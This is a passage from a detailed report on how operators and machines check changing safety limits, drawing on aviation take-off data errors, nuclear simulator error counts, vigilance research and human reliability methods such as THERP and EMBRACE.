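The case for a new rule depends partly on the failure of earlier measures. Since 2016 EASA has issued safety bulletins, recommended extra training and encouraged airlines to search their flight data for near misses. It says these and other steps have not significantly changed the trend. This is evidence against relying on procedures and training alone, though the number of investigated occurrences also rises with traffic and better reporting. The 283 deaths in the sample all date from 2000 to 2006. Since then the harm has mostly been scraped tails and broken lights, and EASA often says luck prevented worse.

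The errors have continued. According to FlightGlobal's *Investigators probe EasyJet take-off data incident at London Luton*, the crew of an EasyJet Airbus A320 in June 2025 calculated their take-off for the full length of the runway but started from an intersection, where they had 1,771 metres instead of 2,162. They took off safely. EasyJet had already investigated and acted on several earlier data errors. Airbus offers a function that compares the runway ahead with the distance needed, but only 4% of A320s had it at the end of 2024.

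### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-01, would require the two checks before take-off on all new designs of large aeroplane. Most airliners and large freighters, but not business jets or regional turboprops, would also need to monitor performance during the take-off run. Since a new design appears only about once every five years, the proposal also covers newly built aircraft of existing types, starting six years after the regulation takes effect.

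The proposed rules would not require airlines to modify aircraft already in service. Manufacturers told EASA that modifications would be technically impossible on some old designs and too expensive on others. EASA estimates that 92% of the fleet would have the equipment 25 years after the rules take effect.

Italian investigators who examined a LATAM Boeing 777 that dragged its tail along a runway in Milan, after its crew made a 100-tonne weight error, have objected to that pace. FlightGlobal's *Figure skating* reports that they consider the proposal significant but say it leaves out the aircraft most exposed to the risk and would not apply to new-build aircraft until around 2033. The objection is fair, and a cheaper partial remedy exists for some of those aircraft. A software update added the temperature comparison that would have caught the Belfast error, though the FAA told the AAIB that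 some 737s might have hardware compatibility problems.

The timetable has probably slipped. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the agency's formal opinion for the second quarter of 2026 and the European Commission's regulation for the fourth. In August, EASA's web page for the proposal still listed no opinion or decision.

The detailed technical standard is also unfinished. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing it together. An earlier European group gave up in 2015, partly because the technology was not mature, and the present effort began in 2024. In its 2025 minutes (RTCA, 2025), the joint group called its schedule optimistic because the standard might have to cover take-offs in which an engine fails. By January 2026, according to RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy* (2026), the group was proposing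 to publish in June 2027. EUROCAE's *WG-129* gives a target of 31 March 2027. The group still had to discuss alerts and minimum accuracy in August 2026, according to the agenda in RTCA's *11th Meeting* (2026).

The British regulator had not decided by January whether to require the equipment. More than nine years after Belfast, airlines can buy new aircraft with acceleration monitors, and investigators and standards writers largely agree that they should. But the latest published documents contain only a proposed rule and a draft standard.

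Some of the delay comes from design problems. The joint group discussed an aircraft that accelerates so slowly that it never reaches the speed at which the system makes its comparison. A separate check for very low acceleration would cover this, but in January the members could not agree whether to require one.

Alert rates are another difficulty. Airbus told the group that its checks on A320s had warned of disagreeing take-off speeds about once in 200 take-offs, of an aircraft not being on the programmed runway about once in 3,300, and of a runway being too short about once in 100,000. A pilot who makes 500 take-offs a year would see the first warning two or three times a year and the last once in 200 years. The figures don't separate true alerts from false ones. The difference matters because Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms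 of Varying Reliability*, found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true.

### Drawing the limit beside the reading

A machine can calculate the limit and draw it next to the reading instead of sounding an alarm, so that the operator can see the margin shrink. For the reactor vessel, the display would plot the current temperature and pressure as a dot on the brittle-fracture graph, with a trail to show where it was heading. The crew would no longer have to remember to consider the two gauge readings together.

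Vicente and Rasmussen set out a general method for this in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). Designers work out the physical constraints on a plant, such as the balance between heat going in and heat coming out, and draw them as shapes. A fault shows up as a broken shape, even if nobody foresaw it. In this respect the method has the same aim as teaching operators why the limit exists, but it puts the explanation on the screen.

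Much of the early evidence came from a simulated plant with two water tanks, pumps, valves and heaters. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run it almost every working day for six months. Half used a display that showed only the state of the equipment. The other half used one that also showed the flows of water and energy, and they performed more consistently. Three people per display is a very small sample, but six months of practice makes it less likely that the result reflected only first impressions of the displays.

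*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns and colleagues, 2008) used a more realistic setting, testing licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator with traditional, more modern and ecological displays. The ecological displays helped operators understand what was happening in unanticipated scenarios, for which crews had no procedure, but gave no clear advantage in scenarios that the plant's designers had planned for. The theory predicts this pattern. A plant with good procedures might therefore see little benefit from ecological displays for years.

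A display that shows the current limit spares people from remembering or calculating it, but someone still has to look at it. In the Colgan accident, the Q400's low-speed cue already showed a moving limit beside the airspeed, and neither pilot remarked on it as it rose.

### Alarms that follow the state of the plant

An alarm works whether or not anyone is looking, but a fixed threshold works poorly when the limit changes during the process. In the Paterson dye process, an alarm fixed at 110°C, the upper limit for an early step, would also have sounded later in every normal batch, and operators would soon have ignored it. An alarm fixed at 160°C would not have sounded when batch 3 reached 134°C too early.

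A state-based alarm changes its threshold as the process moves from one step to the next. At Paterson, it could have sounded above 110°C in the early step and above 153°C in the last one. The same technique can silence alarms that are irrelevant in the current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump the crew has shut down on purpose.

The speed at which an aircraft's stall warning is set to sound can determine whether it comes before the stall. At Pueblo, the Citation stalled before slowing to the speed at which its warning was designed to sound. The Q400's captain had raised the warning speed for icing, and the warning came before the stall.

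The experimental evidence for having a machine make the comparison is weaker than the logical argument. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tested professional nuclear crews in a simulator with several alarm designs, some of which filtered out alarms that were irrelevant or redundant at the time. The crews clearly preferred some designs, but the designs made little measurable difference to how well they handled the faults. Good crews may have compensated for poor alarms. The experiment also dealt mainly with removing unhelpful alarms, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding a helpful alarm for a breach that a fixed threshold would miss.

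The system also has to identify which state the plant is in. At Paterson the operator could have pressed a button at the start of each step, but pressing it early would have raised the alarm threshold while the batch was still full of unreacted chemicals. The computer could instead have inferred the step from the valves and the clock. But the danger depended on how much of the batch had yet to react, which is much harder to measure than temperature.

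### Procedures that evaluate their own conditions

Computer-based procedures can make the comparison as part of the written step. The simplest only show the page on a screen. More capable ones fetch the current readings, work out whether the condition in an "IF" step is true, and mark the answer for the operator to confirm. Some can also operate the equipment.

Automatic comparison is most useful for continuous steps, which the operator otherwise has to keep in mind while doing other work. A computer can keep evaluating a step's condition and show the step again when the condition becomes true. It can also calculate the pressure limit from the full curve, so nobody has to interpolate between rows of a table.

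Converse (1995) compared one such system with paper procedures in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA-II)*. Eight teams of two licensed operators ran a scaled-down reactor simulator under normal conditions and in two accidents. During the accidents, they made half as many errors with the computer as with paper, but took longer to start the procedure. In normal operation, errors and speed did not differ. This is encouraging for such a small study, but the operators used a simplified plant, and the study tested the whole system, not just its automatic evaluation of conditions.

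A computer will also evaluate a condition exactly as written. Crews in Roth and colleagues' study had learned to count steam generator pressure as "stable or increasing" even when their own cooling was lowering it. A computer that read only the gauge would judge the condition false and could send the crew to the wrong procedure. The procedure's writer could add the crew's cooling to the condition, but would first have to realise that experienced operators were making this correction themselves.

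### When the machine has the wrong condition

The Belfast case is also evidence against trusting machines with the comparison. The flight management computer calculated the correct fan speed for the temperature it had, but that temperature was 68 degrees too low. It displayed the result to a fraction of a per cent, with no sign that the temperature was wrong, whereas a pilot guessing at a number might have sounded unsure.

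All the designs above depend on accurate sensors. If a thermometer reads too high, a display will draw the limit in the wrong place, an alarm will move its threshold to the wrong value, and a procedure will mark the wrong answer. Reising and Sanderson (2004) tested a version of this problem in *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to diagnose faults. The ecological display helped when the plant had plenty of sensors, but its advantage shrank when the computer had to derive much of the displayed information from only a few.

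Airbus's runway check has a similar gap. It gets the length of each runway from a database and does not take into account the notices that airports issue when construction work closes part of a runway, so it cannot alert pilots that the remaining length is too short. Six of the 118 occurrences that EASA reviewed involved a crew that had not followed such a notice. The system and the crew can both overlook the closure, and the crew may then take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the runway is long enough.

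The usual reply is that the condition should come from a source independent of the person who might get it wrong. This source can be crude. A temperature probe on a parked aircraft may read several degrees too warm in the sun, which would make it a doubtful basis for setting thrust but easily good enough to show that −52°C is wrong. A tolerance of 15 degrees would ignore most errors in the probe and still catch the Belfast entry, whose error exceeded that tolerance by 53 degrees. An acceleration monitor's independence is more useful because it measures the actual effect of thrust and weight on the aircraft. But its designer has to make sure that the expected acceleration is not calculated from the same wrong entry, or the expected and measured values may agree despite the error.

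Checking the crew's entry against an independent probe produces false alerts. Suppose that the crew enters the wrong temperature once in 1,000 flights and the probe is wrong equally often. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one flight in a million. But the system will raise an alert on about two flights in 1,000, and the crew's entry will be correct on half of those. A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, so the crew needs a third source, such as the airport's weather report, and time to consult it.

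Some conditions are expensive to measure. Weighing an aircraft would provide an independent check on the weight its crew entered, and engineers have been trying to build scales into landing gear since the 1940s. EASA recounts that the few airlines that tried early systems found them inaccurate, unreliable and slow to calibrate. The airlines came to distrust the readings, and many removed the equipment or switched it off. Airbus certified a better system in the 1990s, but customers did not want it, probably because of the cost. Few aircraft have such a system today. Nothing else would have prevented eight of the occurrences EASA considered, but EASA did not propose to require the equipment on that basis.

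A machine that cannot get the condition should at least indicate this. Runway conditions such as ice or standing water may fall outside the standard, and according to RTCA, members of the joint standards group thought the system should then have to indicate that it was unavailable. This is better than showing nothing, which the crew could take as reassurance, because the crew knows to rely on its own calculation.

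A monitor can also fail without any indication. EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) would allow this to happen up to once in every 1,000 flight hours. A hidden failure lasts until someone finds it. At the maximum rate, a monitor tested every 500 flight hours would be out of action about 21% of the time on average, compared with about 0.5% for one tested every 10 hours. EASA treats such a loss as minor, reasoning that the aircraft flies normally without the monitor and the crew remains responsible for a safe take-off.

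That reasoning holds only if the crew keeps checking as carefully as before. Operators may well become less careful when they know a machine is also checking, and simulator experiments have found such lapses. Autothrust had already made the Belfast pilots less directly involved in setting thrust. If a later crew takes less care over its entries because it expects the computer to catch mistakes, the computer has to be more reliable to keep the risk the same.

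After the incident, Sunwing began installing the software that compares the entered temperature with the sensed one. It also had the pilots' tablets display the fan speed and told crews to check that figure against the flight management computer's. This check needed no new sensor and can catch other errors in the thrust setting, but it works only when the pilots compare the two numbers.

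## How often people err when told to check and when left to notice

Sunwing's pilots can fail at their new check by comparing the two fan speeds wrongly or by not thinking to compare them. The four views differ partly over which failure is more common. If trained people often get a comparison wrong even when they try to make it, a machine should make it for them. If they usually get it right but often don't think to make it, a well-timed prompt would prevent most missed breaches, and a better understanding of the limit might too.

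Researchers have far more evidence on prompted checks than on unprompted monitoring. They have counted thousands of prompted checks in nuclear simulators, where a procedure specifies when someone should look. Unprompted monitoring has no set time to look, so researchers have studied it mainly through laboratory tasks and a few small simulator experiments.

### Licensed crews with a procedure to follow

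The largest counts come from HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), a project of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Between 2017 and 2019 it collected 165 records of licensed crews in regular training on full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole control room of the crew's own plant. The control rooms were fully digital, with four or five screens for each operator and a large panel that showed everyone the same overview. The crews dealt with 20 scenarios, including leaks, a loss of all feedwater and a failure of the computerised procedure system.

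Analysts went through the recordings and sorted what the crews did into 22 types of task. Each time a procedure called for a task, they counted an opportunity. They counted an error of omission if the crew skipped the task and an error of commission if the crew did it wrongly. Park and colleagues give these counts for checks of instruments:

| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
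| Compare a reading with a stated value | 6,930 | 1 | 0.014% |
| Compare pressure and temperature with the curve | 256 | 0 | – |
| Check whether a reading is in its normal range | 1,594 | 0 | – |
| Judge a trend | 2,121 | 4 | 0.19% |
| Check the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.20% |

Including the other instrument checks, crews made 27 errors in 22,792 opportunities, and none was an omission. In these control rooms, the supervisor reads the step and asks an operator for the reading, and an operator who has just been asked will nearly always answer.

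The supervisor can forget to ask, though. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, counted errors in 223 training sessions in older control rooms with analogue instruments. Supervisors failed to ask for a reading 13 times in 2,898 (0.45%), about as often as operators made errors in instrument checks (17 in 4,162, or 0.41%).

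Crews in the older control rooms also made 6 errors in 395 comparisons of a reading with a stated value, or 1.5%, about a hundred times the digital rate. Digital displays may be easier to read, but the plants and scenarios also differed. The figure of 1 in 6,930 therefore describes modern digital control rooms, and operators reading needle gauges may do worse. The same crews made no errors in 20 comparisons with a curve, but that shows little, because people with a 5% error rate would make no errors in 20 comparisons more than a third of the time.

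Crews in the older rooms had much more trouble diagnosing what was wrong with the plant, and got 8 of 30 diagnoses wrong. Crews in the newer, digital rooms got all 12 of theirs right, but 12 is too few to show that those rooms eliminate such errors.

### What zero errors in 256 allows

Nobody would conclude from 256 error-free curve checks that crews never get one wrong. Park and colleagues estimated the underlying rate with a Bayesian method that assumes almost nothing about it beforehand. Their averages match a simple rule:

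*estimated error rate = (errors + ½) / (opportunities + 1)*

For the curve checks, the estimated error rate is 0.5/257, or about 0.2%. The method also gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 0.75%. A more traditional calculation gives an upper limit of 1.2%, the rate at which crews would still get all 256 checks right about one time in 20. The data therefore make an error rate of 1 in 50 very unlikely, but 1 in 150 remains possible.

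Suppose a crew compares pressure and temperature with the curve every half hour during a two-day heatup, which makes 96 checks. At an error rate of 0.2%, the crew has a 17% chance of getting at least one wrong. At 0.75%, the chance is 51%. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the margin is usually wide.

The same rule gives about 0.02% for comparing a reading with a stated value, roughly a ninth of the estimate for the curve. The estimate for the curve is higher only because the crews used it less often, so the difference doesn't show that the curve is harder to use. If both tasks had an error rate of 1 in 6,930, crews would have a 96% chance of making no errors in 256 curve checks.

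### People working alone

Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP experiments (Simplified Human Error Experimental Program) provide a better test of whether the curve is harder. They involved 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each person worked alone on a simplified simulator with paper procedures. The Rancor simulator imitates the main features of a small plant. The Compact Nuclear Simulator is more complicated, and only it has a curve to check.

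| Who made the check | Errors against the curve | Errors against a stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed crews, full-scope simulator | 0 in 256 | 1 in 6,930 |
| Licensed operators alone, compact simulator | 1 in 70 (1.4%) | 0 in 1,257 |
| Students alone, compact simulator | 3 in 65 (4.6%) | 0 in 1,216 |

The groups in the middle column are not strictly comparable, although crews appear to do better than single operators, and single operators better than students. The crews used simulators of their own plants, with computerised procedures and colleagues beside them, while the SHEEP participants had an unfamiliar, simplified plant and different scenarios.

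Some of the differences could also be due to chance. Crews and single operators together made one error in 326 curve checks. If both groups were equally accurate, that error would fall among the single operators' 70 checks 21% of the time. The evidence for a difference between single operators and students is no stronger. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between students and crews, but differences in equipment, experience or teamwork could each explain it.

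Comparing the two tasks within one group avoids most of these problems, because the people and the simulator are the same. The students made three errors in 65 curve checks and none in 1,216 comparisons with a stated value. If the tasks were equally easy, all three errors would fall on curve checks only about once in 8,000 times. One confused student might have made all three, which would weaken the result considerably, but this is still the best evidence in these data that novices find it harder to compare a reading with a moving limit than with a fixed one.

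All four errors came from people who made the check and got it wrong. Nobody skipped a curve check that the procedure called for. However, neither project could have recorded a failure to think of the curve when no step mentions it, which is the failure that matters most in an unexpected cooldown. In that case, the analyst counts neither an opportunity nor an error.

### Watching a temperature while the automation works

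One of the SHEEP tasks comes closer to unprompted monitoring. Participants on the Rancor simulator had to start up the reactor while using bypass valves to keep the core temperature below 399°C. The reactor shut itself down if the temperature went over that limit. The procedure included a caution to keep watching the temperature, but no later step required a check at a particular moment.

In some startups the students moved the control rods by hand. In others they set a target, pressed "Go" and let the automatic rod control raise the power, which freed them to do other steps. Park and colleagues observed that many students then stopped watching the core temperature, and concluded that automation may increase errors among novices and that expertise may protect against this.

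The statistics behind that conclusion are weak. The correlation between automation and errors was 0.094 for students, 0.035 for licensed operators, and 0.066 for both groups together, so automation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors. The student and combined correlations were significant only at a lenient threshold, which random data would meet one time in ten. The correlation for licensed operators was not significant even at that threshold.

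Park and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of an event. They call the result for both groups, 2.651, a regression coefficient, but also say that automation multiplied the probability of an error by that number. It can't be both, because a logistic coefficient of 2.651 would multiply the odds of an error by about 14. The students' figure of 4.119 would multiply them by more than 60, which is hard to reconcile with such a small correlation unless errors were extremely rare. The figures may be odds ratios, which are close to multipliers of probability when errors are rare, but their meaning is unclear as published.

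The appendix to the same work gives reason to doubt that expertise protects against error. It lists errors from the fully automatic startup, which 15 students and 15 licensed operators carried out. Two students did not check the core temperature and one checked it late. Three licensed operators also checked it late, and the reactor shut down each time. The list records six shutdowns among the operators and three among the students. So the lack of a significant effect among operators is not evidence that they watched the temperature better than the students did.

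On that list, six of 30 people (20%) failed to check the temperature in time. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%. This suggests that a caution to keep watching is much less reliable than a step that requires a reading. The rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.2% for a curve check, though, because a person has many minutes to lose track of a temperature during a startup, while misreading a graph takes only a moment.

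The experiment also can't show that automation caused the lapses. The analysis counted every error in the automated tasks, including cases in which participants went on to the next step too early. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported a more direct test in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (1993). In a simple flight simulator, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which they were supposed to catch. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

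That pattern suggests that people can see the faults but attend to other work when the automation seems dependable. The participants were volunteers with little training, and the faults were more frequent than in a real aircraft.

Some figures for professionals come from SACADA, a database in which American nuclear operators record how they did in simulator training. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of the shift technical advisor, a crew member who watches a computer display of the plant's main safety functions. When one of these functions is in danger, a branch on the display turns from green to red, and the advisor has to notice and tell the supervisor. In similar monitoring tasks, operators failed 2 times in 155, or 1.3%.

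Here the computer had already made the comparison and changed the colour, so the main risk was that the advisor would be attending to something else. The monitoring failure rate is about 30 times the 0.043% that the same paper gives for instrument checks in HuREX when nothing else is urgent. An urgent extra task multiplies the HuREX rate by about 4.5, to 0.19%. The ratio between the monitoring and HuREX rates is only a rough guide because the two databases divide up and score the work differently. The monitoring rate is also based on only two failures, so it could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 4.6%.

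### How attention falls off

Psychologists began to measure lapses like these during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and press a key when it occasionally moved a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half hours. Most of the decline in detection therefore happened early, well within an ordinary shift.

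The double step was easy to see for anyone paying attention, but it vanished within a second. A cold vessel stays cold for hours, so an operator has many more chances to notice it. But the operator has to work out that the margin has gone, whereas Mackworth's participants could see the signal directly.

That difference matters because people find it harder to keep comparing things with a standard they remember than with one they can see. In *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979), Parasuraman found that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals over a session when they had to remember the standard and the events came quickly. They did not get worse when the standard was in view or the events came slowly. In *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995), See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined 138 estimates from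 42 experiments and found that the decline also depended on the kind of signal, such as a change in brightness or a particular digit. No single figure for the effect of remembering a standard therefore applies to every task.

Signal detection theory shows how having to recall a limit can lead to more missed breaches. In the earlier invented example, an operator estimated the margin with a typical error of 50 psi and missed a breach of 50 psi about 16% of the time. If the operator also has to recall the limit, and memory adds a separate error of the same size, the two errors combine to about 71 psi and the operator misses the breach about 24% of the time. Drawing the limit beside the reading removes the memory error, provided the limit is drawn in the right place.

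People told to look for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had grown used to finding nothing, so they gave up sooner and answered "no" more readily.

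Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted known breast cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer. The task was prompted, since each image required a decision. So a prompt makes people look, but they may still look less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

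Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a more hopeful explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people take back their previous answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. Many of the misses in their task had apparently come from pressing "no" too quickly, and people knew at once they had made a mistake. A chance to correct the answer would help an operator who initials a box and then realises the number was wrong, but not one who never looked at the number.

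Lapses could be either more or less common in control rooms than in these experiments. Mumaw and colleagues found in their fieldwork that operators move about, talk and set up reminders for themselves, which should help. Operators also know when trouble is likely, whereas laboratory signals arrive at random. But an operator may wait years for a breach, and no experiment has kept people watching for that long. The laboratory results are good evidence that rare signals and long watches cause misses, but their percentages should not be applied directly to a nuclear plant.

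### Remembering to act when a condition arises

Operators often know they will have to check something later. A supervisor may say, "If the coolant drops below 350°F, arm the relief valves," and the operator then goes back to other work. Psychologists call the ability to remember such an intention at the right time prospective memory. People can fail at it even when they could repeat the instruction word for word.

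Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, studied how often people forget to resume an interrupted task. Participants answered blocks of questions on a computer, which sometimes interrupted a block with a different one. They were supposed to return to the unfinished block before starting anything new, but without a reminder they did so only about half the time. A reminder at the start of the interruption raised the figure to about 65%, and one at the end, when it was time to return, raised it to about 90%.

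*Prospective Memory in an Air Traffic Control Simulation* (Loft, Smith and Bhaskara, 2011) compared two kinds of reminder. Participants had a routine way of accepting aircraft into their sector, but certain aircraft needed a different action. A note that stayed on the screen, listing those aircraft and what to do, was no better than no note. When the note flashed as one of those aircraft arrived, participants made fewer errors and did better at their other work. The Colgan crew's "INCR REF SPEED" message resembled the note that stayed on the screen.

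People can also prompt themselves to some extent by planning a specific action for a specific cue, such as "When I see the temperature reach 350, I will arm the valves." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, meaning that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. This fits the advice to write procedure steps as "IF" or "WHEN" followed by an action. But many of the tests concerned everyday goals, such as exercising or taking pills, and participants made their own plans, so reading somebody else's plan may help less.

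### Turning counts into estimates

Risk analysts need an error rate for each action that a plant's safety depends on, including actions for which nobody has ever counted the errors. The best-known way to estimate one is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces it to psychologist Alan Swain, who presented it in 1962. Much of the early data came from the assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain and his colleagues then adapted the method to power stations, and the final handbook appeared in 1983.

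An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each in a table, and multiplies it by a factor for conditions such as stress. The THERP handbook gives 1% for misreading a value from a graph. Moderately high stress doubles this to 2% for a skilled operator doing a step-by-step task. The 2% figure is close to the SHEEP result for single operators, 1 in 70 (about 1.4%), and higher than the HuREX data suggest for crews. The handbook also has rules for estimating the chance that a second person catches the error.

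THERP separates prompted checks from unprompted monitoring. The draft edition of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) already had separate tables for checking a display on purpose and for spotting a wrong reading during an hourly scan of the panels. The final edition puts the chance of an error in a deliberate check of an ordinary meter without limit marks at 0.3%. If the same meter drifts out of range without an alarm, the chance of missing it is 15% at the first hourly scan, 47% at the second and 67% at the third. The chance rises because an operator who has passed over a reading once is likely to accept it again. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 5% chance that the operator misses it on all three scans.

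Limit marks on the meter reduce the estimated chance of missing a breach at the first scan from 15% to 5%. A context-dependent limit can't have a permanent mark, so on these estimates an operator is three times as likely to miss a breach of one as a breach of a marked limit. But the scanning figures rest heavily on experienced analysts' judgement about unprompted monitoring, and nobody has counted enough real lapses to confirm them.

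EMBRACE, a newer Korean method, takes its basic error rates from HuREX. In *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that the analyst calculates each estimate by adding the chance that the crew makes an error in the procedure to the chance that it acts correctly but too late.

For a step that calls for a curve check, the published rates are:

| Part of the task | Error probability |
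|---|---|
| Go on to the step | 0.000185 |
| Ask for the readings | 0.000062 |
| Compare them with the curve | 0.000110 |
| Total | 0.000357 |

If the analyst judges the crew inattentive, the method multiplies the error rate by 10, from 0.036% to 0.36%. If colleagues then catch half of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.18%.

The chance of acting too late depends on the time available, *Ta*, and the time the crew typically needs, *Tr*:

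*P(too late) = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta/Tr) / 0.3403]*

Here Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and 0.3403 reflects how much crews' speeds vary. If a crew needs 10 minutes and has 20, the chance of being too late is 2.1%, and the whole estimate is about 2.3%. If the crew has 30 minutes, the chance of being too late falls below 0.1%. In this example, warning the crew earlier would reduce the risk more than any improvement in reading the graph.

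The 0.011% error rate for the curve check may be too low. It is about 18 times lower than the 0.2% that Park and colleagues estimated from the curve checks alone, although zero errors in 256 is compatible with both rates. EMBRACE uses the same rate for six kinds of check, including reading a simple value and seeing whether an alarm is on, which assumes that using a curve is just as easy. The students' three errors suggest that it may be harder, at least for novices.

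The factor of 10 for inattentiveness is also questionable. In the 2021 paper's analysis of the HuREX data, only an urgent extra task significantly affected instrument checks, by a factor of about 4.5.

Under the EMBRACE rules in the 2021 paper, an analyst may assume that a crew will take an action no procedure mentions only if there is proof that training has made the crew good at it. This is a sensible precaution in a safety study because it stops a plant from claiming credit for alertness that nobody has measured. It also means that analysts cannot use EMBRACE to estimate how often a crew would notice a breach unprompted.

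The American regulator's IDHEAS methods draw on a wider range of evidence. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, collects results from simulators, working plants, other industries and laboratory experiments into 27 tables, which cover influences such as noise, fatigue and interruptions. An analyst decides which mental functions could fail, such as detection or decision-making, takes a basic error rate for each, and adjusts it for the conditions.

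IDHEAS normally adds the effects of bad conditions, whereas THERP multiplies them. Suppose the basic error rate is 0.1%, and distraction alone would make errors five times as likely and fatigue alone three times. Adding the increases gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 times the basic rate, or 0.7%. Multiplying gives 5 × 3 = 15 times, or 1.5%. The NRC's list of topics that need more research includes the combined effect of several conditions and validation of the model that produces the error probabilities.

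### What critics say of the estimates

THERP has attracted the most criticism, partly because it is the oldest. Kim and colleagues, who developed EMBRACE, object that it relies on analysts' judgement and on old data from analogue control rooms. Xing and colleagues make a similar complaint about many older methods, and warn that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the regulator's decisions. Both groups were promoting a replacement, but their complaint about the data is fair. Other critics say that THERP neglects how people think and the circumstances in which they err. Boring replies that the handbook discusses both, and that later methods built on ideas it introduced.

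*The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (Kirwan and colleagues, 1997) is one of the few direct tests of how accurate human reliability methods are. Thirty British analysts used THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew from records. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a task people get wrong one time in ten from one they get wrong one time in 10,000, but not to choose between two designs when one is expected to halve the errors.

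Analysts still need judgement, even with better data. Kim and colleagues (2021) compared three analyses of the same emergency, in which a crew loses all feedwater and has to cool the reactor another way. All three drew on the SACADA database, but their estimates of the chance of failure were 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1%.

Two of the analyses divided the job into the same three parts, but they disagreed about which part was weakest:

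| Part of the job | Analysis using similar situations | Analysis using only identical situations |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the display has turned red | 1.3% | 0.33% |
| Decide what to do | 0.34% | 5.3% |
| Carry it out | 0.24% | 0.5% |
| Whole job | 1.9% | 6.1% |

The analyst who included similar situations had more data than the others, but was the only one who had to judge which situations were similar enough. A plant manager who read the first analysis would spend money on helping the crew notice the display, while one who read the second would spend it on training supervisors to decide.

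## Whether a second check catches what the first one missed

The plant manager could also spend the money on a second person to repeat the check. If one person misses a breach 1 time in 100, and a second person misses it equally often for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 1 time in 10,000. But the reasons are usually related, because the two people read the same gauge, took the same course or trust each other, so both will miss it more often than that.

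"Double check" can mean three things. In self-checking, the person who made the comparison looks again. In peer checking, a colleague who knows the result looks for mistakes in it. In independent verification, someone who has not seen the result repeats the whole comparison before the two people compare answers. The Belfast pilots calculated their take-off figures separately in this way, but those calculations did not check the temperature they then typed into the flight management computer.

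### The arithmetic of dependence

Dependence is the degree to which one person's failure makes the next person's more likely. In the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann treat it as a continuum and pick out five points, from zero to complete. Write *N* for the chance that the second person would miss the breach if nothing connected the two checks. The formulas then give the chance that the second person misses it when the first already has:

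| Dependence | Second person also misses | If *N* = 1% | Both miss, if the first also misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | About 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The formula for moderate dependence can be written as 1/7 + (6/7)*N*. One time in seven, the second person repeats the first person's error, and otherwise errs at the usual rate, *N*. A more careful checker therefore helps little. Cutting *N* from 1% to 0.1% lowers the second person's chance of a miss only from 15.1% to 14.4%, while reducing the dependence from moderate to low, with *N* still at 1%, lowers it to 6%.

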